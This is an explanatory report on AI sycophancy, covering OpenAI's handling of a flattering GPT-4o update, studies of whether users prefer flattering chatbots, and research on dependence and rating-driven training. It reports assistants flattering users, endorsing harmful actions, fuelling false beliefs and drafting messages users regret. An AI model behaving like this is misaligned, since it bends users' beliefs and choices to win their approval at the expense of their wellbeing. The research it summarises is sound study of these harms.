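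On October 27, OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. So the company was pursuing more daily use while discouraging one way of getting it. Whether these aims conflict depends on how much of ChatGPT's daily use comes from reliance, and outsiders can't tell how much does.

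OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that its fans were in revolt again. This time the company went ahead, pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and programmers could still reach it through the API.

The 0.1% figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even 2% is a small minority, though, and the share had fallen to that level while subscribers could still choose between the old model and the newer ones.

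GPT-4o's fans lost the model, but OpenAI wrote that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. After the GPT-5 launch, Newgas, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had suggested that OpenAI could conclude from the protest either that sycophancy is terrifying and it should take pains to avoid it, or that much of a model's popularity depends on sycophancy. OpenAI seems to have acted on a third view, that users were attached to the warmth and that it could provide this without the flattery.

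### What OpenAI has measured since

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with the August one on two new tests. On the test of emotional reliance, the share of answers that complied with the company's policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. On the test of conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, it rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models had handled badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations. But the August version had already been trained against sycophancy and still failed about half of the hard cases on reliance, so reducing flattery evidently didn't solve the problem of dependence.

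From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified these conversations, which makes the estimates hard to check.

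OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's tone in 2026. According to its release notes, it made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January and its answers "more measured and grounded" in February. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3, citing user feedback, and then cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", a small example of an engagement-seeking habit that had got into a released model.

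In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for subscribers, partly so that it would correct users when agreeing with them wouldn't be useful. The announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), gives figures for factual errors but none for this change.

OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes a better test of long conversations. A simulated user reacts to each answer, and graders check every answer rather than just the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on emotional reliance and mental health, but significantly worse on self-harm. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers, so OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it.

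This decision resembles the one about HH, since reassuring results from real users again outweighed a warning from one kind of test. But the April 2025 A/B test measured whether people liked the model, while the August 2026 trials looked for the harmful answers themselves, which provides much better evidence that a model is safe to release.

In September, OpenAI published an open test that it had developed with more than 80 licensed experts (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The test covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI included it in the safety evaluations for its next update in October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026).

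We can't tell from this how sycophantic ChatGPT is now compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI warns that scores from different reports are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing the questions and the graders. The research organization Transluce avoided this problem in August 2026 by running one evaluation on 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. In more than 50,000 simulated conversations, newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

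There is much less evidence on everyday flattery. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users still found it as bad as ever in September 2026, but the results of the reporter's own five tests didn't match their complaints.

### Why the A/B test and the public disagreed

HH did better in the A/B test, but the public reaction a few days later was strongly negative. If both count as market responses, they were opposite responses within about a week. There are at least three possible explanations.

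One possible explanation is that the A/B test averaged over everyone, while the complaints came from users who felt strongly. Suppose HH made 95% of users one percentage point more likely to return the next day, and the other 5% ten points less likely. The average would rise by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so HH would win the A/B test. But 5% of 500 million weekly users is 25 million people with a reason to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the April complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users". The people who campaigned for GPT-4o in August were also a minority, though probably a different one.

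Tastes seem divided. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, had evaluators compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with 9% ties. Surge described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional". Paid evaluators are not ordinary users, and HH was not in the comparison. Still, with preferences this evenly split, either default would disappoint many people.

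The complaints about HH that weekend in April don't seem to have come from users growing tired of flattery over time. OpenAI's first account was close to this explanation, which is why the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a test that measures daily return has to run for at least a couple of days, and the complaints began right away, so the critics had no more experience of HH than the testers did, and possibly less. GPT-4o's most loyal users had known the model for months, and their attachment had evidently survived. Long exposure does matter for dependence and harm.

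The third possibility is that people enjoyed the flattery in private but found it embarrassing in public. In an A/B test, each person sees only the answers to their own questions, and praise for one's own idea can seem like good judgment. After the release, people could compare answers and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone, including someone who proposed a soggy cereal cafe, which made its praise worth very little. This explanation fits the speed of the reaction better than exposure does, but it is an inference, and no published data tests it. It also can't explain why people openly defended GPT-4o in August, though they may have been defending its warmth rather than its flattery.

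The most plausible account of April combines the first and third explanations. A minority of users disliked HH from the start, and public examples of its flattery showed them they were not alone and made the fault obvious to others. OpenAI could check this by comparing return rates among different kinds of users before and after that weekend, but it has not published such figures.

The case shows that a company that selects models by how users rate them and whether they return daily can choose a sycophantic one despite the doubts of the people hired to judge its behavior. The evidence that users came back because of the flattery is weaker, since HH's memory and data had also changed.

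GPT-5 doesn't settle the question, because it changed much more than the level of flattery. The new system switched automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and it faced stronger rivals. Turley's complaint that it wasn't connecting with users could reflect any of these things. OpenAI measured sycophancy in its early A/B tests of GPT-5, but its published results don't show whether users who got less flattery came back less often. Outside researchers have had to study the question through experiments that vary only the flattery.

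## Whether users choose flattering assistants

Experiments that vary only how much an assistant flatters its users have had conflicting results. In some, people trusted the flattering version more and wanted to use it again. In another, which covered 30 kinds of decision, people slightly preferred the less flattering version. The results differ partly because the studies count different behaviors as flattery, and partly because they compare it with different alternatives.

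### Agreement, praise and approval

An assistant can agree with a user's false claim, praise their talents, or approve of something they did, and it can do any of these without the others. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting them.

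*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors they describe by target and by openness. The target is either the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their abilities or feelings), and the behavior is either open or implicit. Open agreement with checkable errors appeared in 44 of the papers, and open praise of the user's abilities or character in 12. Sixteen covered assistants that pick arguments and framings that favor the user's opinion without endorsing it outright.

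A model can be more sycophantic than its competitors in one situation and less so in another. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures whether models give in when users dispute facts, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures how models respond to people asking for personal advice.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed a lot about what it was. Agreement between raters was 0.18, where 1 is complete agreement. The average rating was 1.74 for unwarranted praise and 0.21 for deferential language. About three quarters of the researchers thought that users prefer sycophantic answers.

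Steve Rathje and colleagues tested two types of flattery separately in the last of three experiments on political topics, as described by PsyPost. Validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. If people return to what they enjoy, the market favors validation, and one-sidedness spreads only where it accompanies validation.

### Evidence that people prefer flattery

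Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of their answers, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The Decoder reports a range of 38 to 55 points across the models. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

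The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed their behavior, about as often as ordinary assistants do, or disapproved of it.

After the real conversations, people who had received approval rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

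People still rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Making the answers warmer or more neutral in tone did not change their effect on people's judgments. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions".

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as approval. The 13% difference is therefore between a chatbot that approves and one that disapproves, and some of it may be dislike of being told off. It is also based on what people said they would do, and the experiments didn't track whether they came back.

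Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 people and used GPT-4o throughout. They instructed the sycophantic version to support the user's views, and used a second pass to remove any validating language from the neutral version's answers. Some studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

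The early studies looked at what people get from flattery. When 228 participants rated the kinds of support they wanted, they valued understanding and recognition far more from friends and family than from AI. Another 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on understanding and recognition, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, but no higher on practical advice. In a third study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that making someone close to them understand would take slightly more effort.

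The longest study, which lasted three weeks, assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people. The effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations each.

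The trial provides little evidence about retention. About 84% of the people with chatbots completed every session, with no significant difference between the three versions, but these participants earned a bonus for finishing, which ordinary app users don't get.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

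This is the most direct evidence that users can prefer a flattering assistant when given a choice. But participants had only three exchanges with each assistant before choosing, and 45.4% chose one of the other two. A market with room for several products could serve both groups.

### Evidence that more flattery doesn't help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied what people do after talking to a flattering assistant. Each of the 1,510 American participants was given ten of 30 tasks that economists commonly use, such as investing savings, estimating a tax bill, or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. In the giving task, for example, they had $3 and could lean toward sending a little or a lot.

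Participants then decided alone in some tasks, and in others they first chatted for about three minutes with one of two assistants. One assistant imitated an ordinary product such as ChatGPT, while the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary assistant was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, but it still drew people with opposite leanings closer together. Those leaning toward the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar participants who decided alone, and those leaning toward the lower option chose 0.10 higher. The gap between the two groups was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without AI, a reduction of about a fifth. People's answers also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

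Yes-or-no tasks account for part of this result, because anyone who changes their mind on one has to move all the way to the other answer. When the researchers used participants' certainty instead of their choices on the three yes-or-no tasks, the gap shrank by only 0.13. It still shrank, although 82.3% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push the groups apart.

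The more sycophantic assistant raised the share of supportive arguments to 77% and removed most of the convergence, but it did not drive people significantly further apart than if they had decided alone.

Participants liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a difference that could easily be chance (p < 0.10). This choice had real consequences for a few randomly selected participants. The underlying model mattered much more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. In this setting, a developer would gain far more customers by improving the model than by adjusting how much it flatters.

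To see how sycophantic the models on the market are, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All the models raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the share of supportive arguments has fallen by an insignificant 0.24 percentage points a year.

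This is good evidence against a steep rise in one kind of flattery. It could miss a gradual one, for several reasons:

- The messages concerned the experiment's 30 tasks, and the researchers scored only each model's first reply. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest.
- In about 27% of cases, the reply contained no argument for either side. The researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which makes models look more alike.
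- Claude Sonnet 4 scored the older models. It had left the API by the time the newest ones came out, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored those, and a difference between the two scorers could hide a trend.
- Each model counted once, whether it had a thousand users or a billion.

### Why the results differ

One way to reconcile the studies is to look at how much flattery each of them compared.

| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | What people preferred |
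|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Approves about as often as ordinary assistants | More flattering, with 13% higher intention to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Validation removed, or a challenging style | Has instructions to support the user's views | More flattering, chosen by 54.6% from three versions |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary assistant | Has instructions to build confidence in the user's leaning | Less flattering, by 1.5 percentage points |

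The two studies with results favoring flattery compared it with something colder than the assistants people normally use. The third, whose results did not favor flattery, started with an ordinary assistant and made it more flattering. All three results would make sense if people's liking for flattery rises to a peak near the present level and then declines. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point". These three studies tested only two or three levels of flattery each. To find a peak, researchers would have to offer many levels to similar people on the same topics, as others have done for relationship-seeking, in which an AI presents itself as a friend.

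If users like assistants best at a certain level of flattery, a company would gain no users by going above that level and would lose users by going much below it. That level could still be too high for users' own good.

The flat line across the 102 models fits this account, but users' choices could also still be favoring flattery while developers, such as OpenAI since GPT-5, train it out at about the same rate. If developers eased off this training, flattery should stay where it is if users are content with the present level, but rise if developers had been holding it down. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it measured models' behavior but not its causes.

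The topics differed too. Approval may matter more to people asking about a quarrel with a friend than to people asking for a tax estimate, because the quarrel is more likely to have hurt their feelings. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved decisions such as sharing money with strangers. They acknowledge that flattery could have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identities. Their participants also asked for AI less often when a task was moral, and more often when it was complex or had a correct answer, where reassurance is less useful.

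Topic doesn't seem to explain everything, though. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared their sycophantic and neutral chatbots on personal conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that some of the harm in their experiments came from comparing approval with disapproval. None of these studies let people in the middle of a real quarrel choose between ordinary and exaggerated flattery, so the effect of topic on preference remains unknown.

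Users may also discount flattery that they expect, as in a model described by Conlon and Schwardmann. Suppose a chatbot's honest estimate is 50, but it answers 60 because the user is hoping for a high number. A user who expects ten points of flattery subtracts them and arrives at 50. If a new version adds 20 points and answers 70, the same user still subtracts ten and ends up at 60. A newcomer who expects no flattery also ends up at 60 when using the old version.

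In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, though frequent users may just be better at getting information out of a chatbot. In contrary evidence from Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted an answer less when told that it came from AI rather than a person, but its approval influenced their judgment just as much. Participants often called flattering answers "objective" or "fair", which suggests they hadn't noticed the slant and so wouldn't correct for it.

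Even users who correct perfectly for flattery may still enjoy it, so discounting can protect their decisions without removing their reason to come back. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the 12 conversations. The user quoted in the headline of Caddy (2026), *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, had evidently recognized the flattery and liked it anyway.

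### What people do when they notice

People notice compliments more easily than agreement. In an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, a chatbot changed its opinions to match the user's. When it also complimented participants, they grew skeptical. Without the compliments, they were much less likely to notice the changes of opinion, and many found the chatbot more authentic. A company that responded to complaints about flattery by removing the compliments could end up with an assistant that agrees just as readily and that users trust more.

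*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people notice that an assistant is flattering them. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users recognized stock phrases, such as praise for the question before every answer. Others tested the assistant by proposing a deliberately bad business plan, pretending to be someone else, asking the same question with the opposite slant, or giving the same work to Claude or Gemini to see if it got the same praise.

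What they did next varied:

- Some changed the assistant's instructions, telling it to challenge faulty reasoning, or worded their questions so as not to reveal the answer they hoped for. About 8% of the discussions mentioned custom prompts or instructions of this sort.
- Others skipped the compliments. One user's eyes had learned to jump to where the content began.
- Some moved to a competitor, such as Grok.
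- A few stopped discussing personal matters with AI and kept it for practical tasks.

Not everyone wanted less flattery. Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about it in 9.96% of the discussions and negative ones in 9.46%. Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma described the validation as helpful, and a few credited it with saving their lives. The counts are rough because they come from matching words against lists, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users. Still, the discussions are evidence that not everyone who recognizes flattery dislikes it.

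These responses put very different amounts of pressure on a developer. A user who skips the compliments looks the same in the usage data as one who enjoys them. Custom instructions leave a record, but they solve the problem for that user, who then has less reason to leave. When a user switches assistants, the company loses a customer, but the new assistant will probably flatter too, since all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey favored the user's leaning to some degree. A user who gives up personal conversations with AI also stops rating them, so the remaining ratings come from people who are more likely to enjoy being flattered.

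## Users' immediate ratings and their long-term benefit

People usually rate an assistant's answers within moments of reading them, before they can know how much good the answers did. If first impressions predict benefit well, a market that follows them will favor beneficial assistants. How well they predict it depends on what we mean by benefit.

Long-term benefit can mean that a person is still glad, weeks later, about a conversation and what they did because of it. An early rating can't include regret that hasn't happened yet. Benefit can also mean better health, but loneliness and depression change slowly, so a chat can cheer someone up for an evening without affecting either. It can mean skill, judged by what the user can do without the AI. A student who has just got a right answer can't easily tell how much more they would have learned by working it out. Benefit can also mean objective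 results, such as time saved. To judge those, users need to know how the same task would have gone without AI, and they normally do each task only once.

### When people use more than they want

A developer who ignores ratings and watches what people do can still misjudge what they value, because people may spend an hour on something they don't value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. It compares the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl, but a host who goes by the empty bowl will refill it either way.

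In the model, a person works through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one there is a probability q that, on reflection, they still want more. Each item also has a probability p of pulling them straight on to the next by impulse, whether they want it or not. The paper calls p "moreishness". While the person still wants more, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs them W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing and still cost W. So:

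expected items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that the person wants and the second covers the part that impulse adds. People in the model foresee how a visit will go, and they stay away if the expected net benefit is negative. Here are some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
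|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

An A/B test that counted items would score the second and third rows equally, although users benefit more than twice as much in one as in the other. If a platform kept raising p, usage would climb to 20 items and then collapse as people quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

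The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but misreads their behavior. Moreishness isn't always bad, since tempting content can also be more enjoyable. If each increase of 0.1 in p also raised v by 0.04, net benefit in the example would rise from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5 and then fall, while usage would keep rising well past that point.

The paper is about feeds, but a chatbot plausibly raises p in the same way when it ends its answers with a teaser, as ChatGPT did until OpenAI cut back on this in 2026. The model optimistically assumes that people accurately predict what a visit will do for them and that using a product doesn't change what they want afterwards. A large trial has since tested the second assumption on chatbots.

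### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI.

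The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings, talk about its supposed experiences and show interest in its bond with the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers used five intensities from −1 (most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unaltered. In tests, simulated users who asked the steered model to change its manner had little effect, but they easily changed the manner of a model that had only been given written instructions.

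Between April and June 2025, a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half debated British policy. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and, about a month later, answered a survey.

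After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout.

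A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would therefore have overestimated the appeal of friendliness almost threefold. The developer would still have picked the version that users found more engaging four weeks later. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared after about 31 sessions, a little over six weeks, but the trial lasted four weeks.

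Participants grew more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Every Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same period, though, they felt less and less understood by the AI. By the end, users of the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect a month later. So using the product changed what people wanted, contrary to the simplifying assumption in the model of impulse and choice.

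Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by the direction of their individual trends. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% and fell together in 18%, while 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The other 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. Because everyone was placed in one of the four groups, some of the 23% are probably there by chance. The difference between versions is more informative. One additional person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

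After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI had the same emotional health, and their social health differed by an insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters liked the AI more at first than those who debated policy, but ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have hurt anyone, because relative to the single-session group, the policy debaters improved and the others stayed the same. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the four-week and single-session studies.

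The trial suggests that the appeal of a friendlier AI is roughly uncorrelated with its benefit to users' psychological health. A developer who chose the friendlier version would have made its users more attached without improving or harming their psychological health.

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the AI's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about +0.28. Raising the setting by one unit added about 2.4 points, so if the trend continued, new models would reach +0.5 in roughly seven months. This estimate is crude because different AI graders produced the two figures.

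If companies were following first impressions, we would expect this rise toward the level that people like best, and we would expect it to stop there. Models released in 2026 could show whether it does. The trend alone can't show that users' choices caused it. It also looks odd given that Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend in one-sided arguments, because steering Llama toward relationships also made it much more sycophantic. Perhaps developers were training against excessive agreement while letting warmth increase, as OpenAI tried to do after GPT-4o.

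The trial provides little evidence about retention because the researchers paid participants to turn up. Llama-3.1 was also far less capable than the leading models of the time, and a better conversationalist might hold people's interest for longer.

### What users upvote

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each:

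- Reality distortion, as when the assistant tells a user that neighbors and police really are conspiring against them.
- Value judgment distortion, as when a user keeps asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion, as when a user sends a love interest messages that the assistant scripted word for word, and returns for the next one.

Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% in software development.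 Evidence that a distortion had taken place was scarcer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, though users often have no reason to report what happened.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones does not fully explain it.

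Ratings were well below average, however, when users had evidently acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't theirs. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings are low partly because the researchers often recognized these cases by the user's regret. But they show that a thumbs-down can reflect harm that the user has noticed. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings, since people who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to complain about it.

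The comparison has other weaknesses. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a rater may have approved of the help with a cover letter and ignored the bad advice that came after it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier's labels were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. People who use Claude may also differ from the users of other assistants, and those who rate it are even more likely to.

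The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the rise was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it. A shift toward riskier topics doesn't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. A change in who rates conversations may be responsible. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 risky ones and 400 complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though the assistant treats people as it did before.

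A company that trained directly on these thumbs ratings could end up rewarding the risky behavior. It can put a reward model between the ratings and the assistant, and the researchers tested whether that helps. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and kept the 360 most effective. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a reward model to pick the best. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers didn't much change how often the selected answer was disempowering. The reward model lacked the strong preference for such answers that the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

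### A tutor that gives the answers

Unlike most users of AI, schools can take the assistant away and test what students can do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025). In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students practiced on problems, and then they took an exam without any help.

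During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which also used GPT-4 but came with the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with books and notes alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than the students who had practiced without AI, while the GPT Tutor students did about the same as that group.

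*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines why the students did worse on the exam. Their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that they had used the tool as a crutch. GPT Base may also have taught students its mistakes, since it got only 51% of the answers right when the researchers tested it, but those errors don't seem to account for most of the loss.

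The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. According to Knowledge at Wharton, teachers made the opposite mistake and tended to dismiss the advantages of AI.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, even though they can see whether their code runs. In early 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers work on tasks in their own projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The blogger Philipp Dubach writes that the study covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

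That result is now out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial that began in August 2025. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for ten of the original developers and 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that benefit most from AI, so METR believes the true speedup was larger than the measured one.

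Reluctance to work without AI is what psychologists call wanting, and it doesn't prove that AI helps. Developers in early 2025 felt faster with AI when they were actually slower, while those in 2026 feel faster and probably are. Because both groups reported a speedup, their reports alone couldn't show whether AI had actually made them faster.

People also tend to judge speed when they mean to judge value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in minutes instead of days, even though the project didn't need it. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

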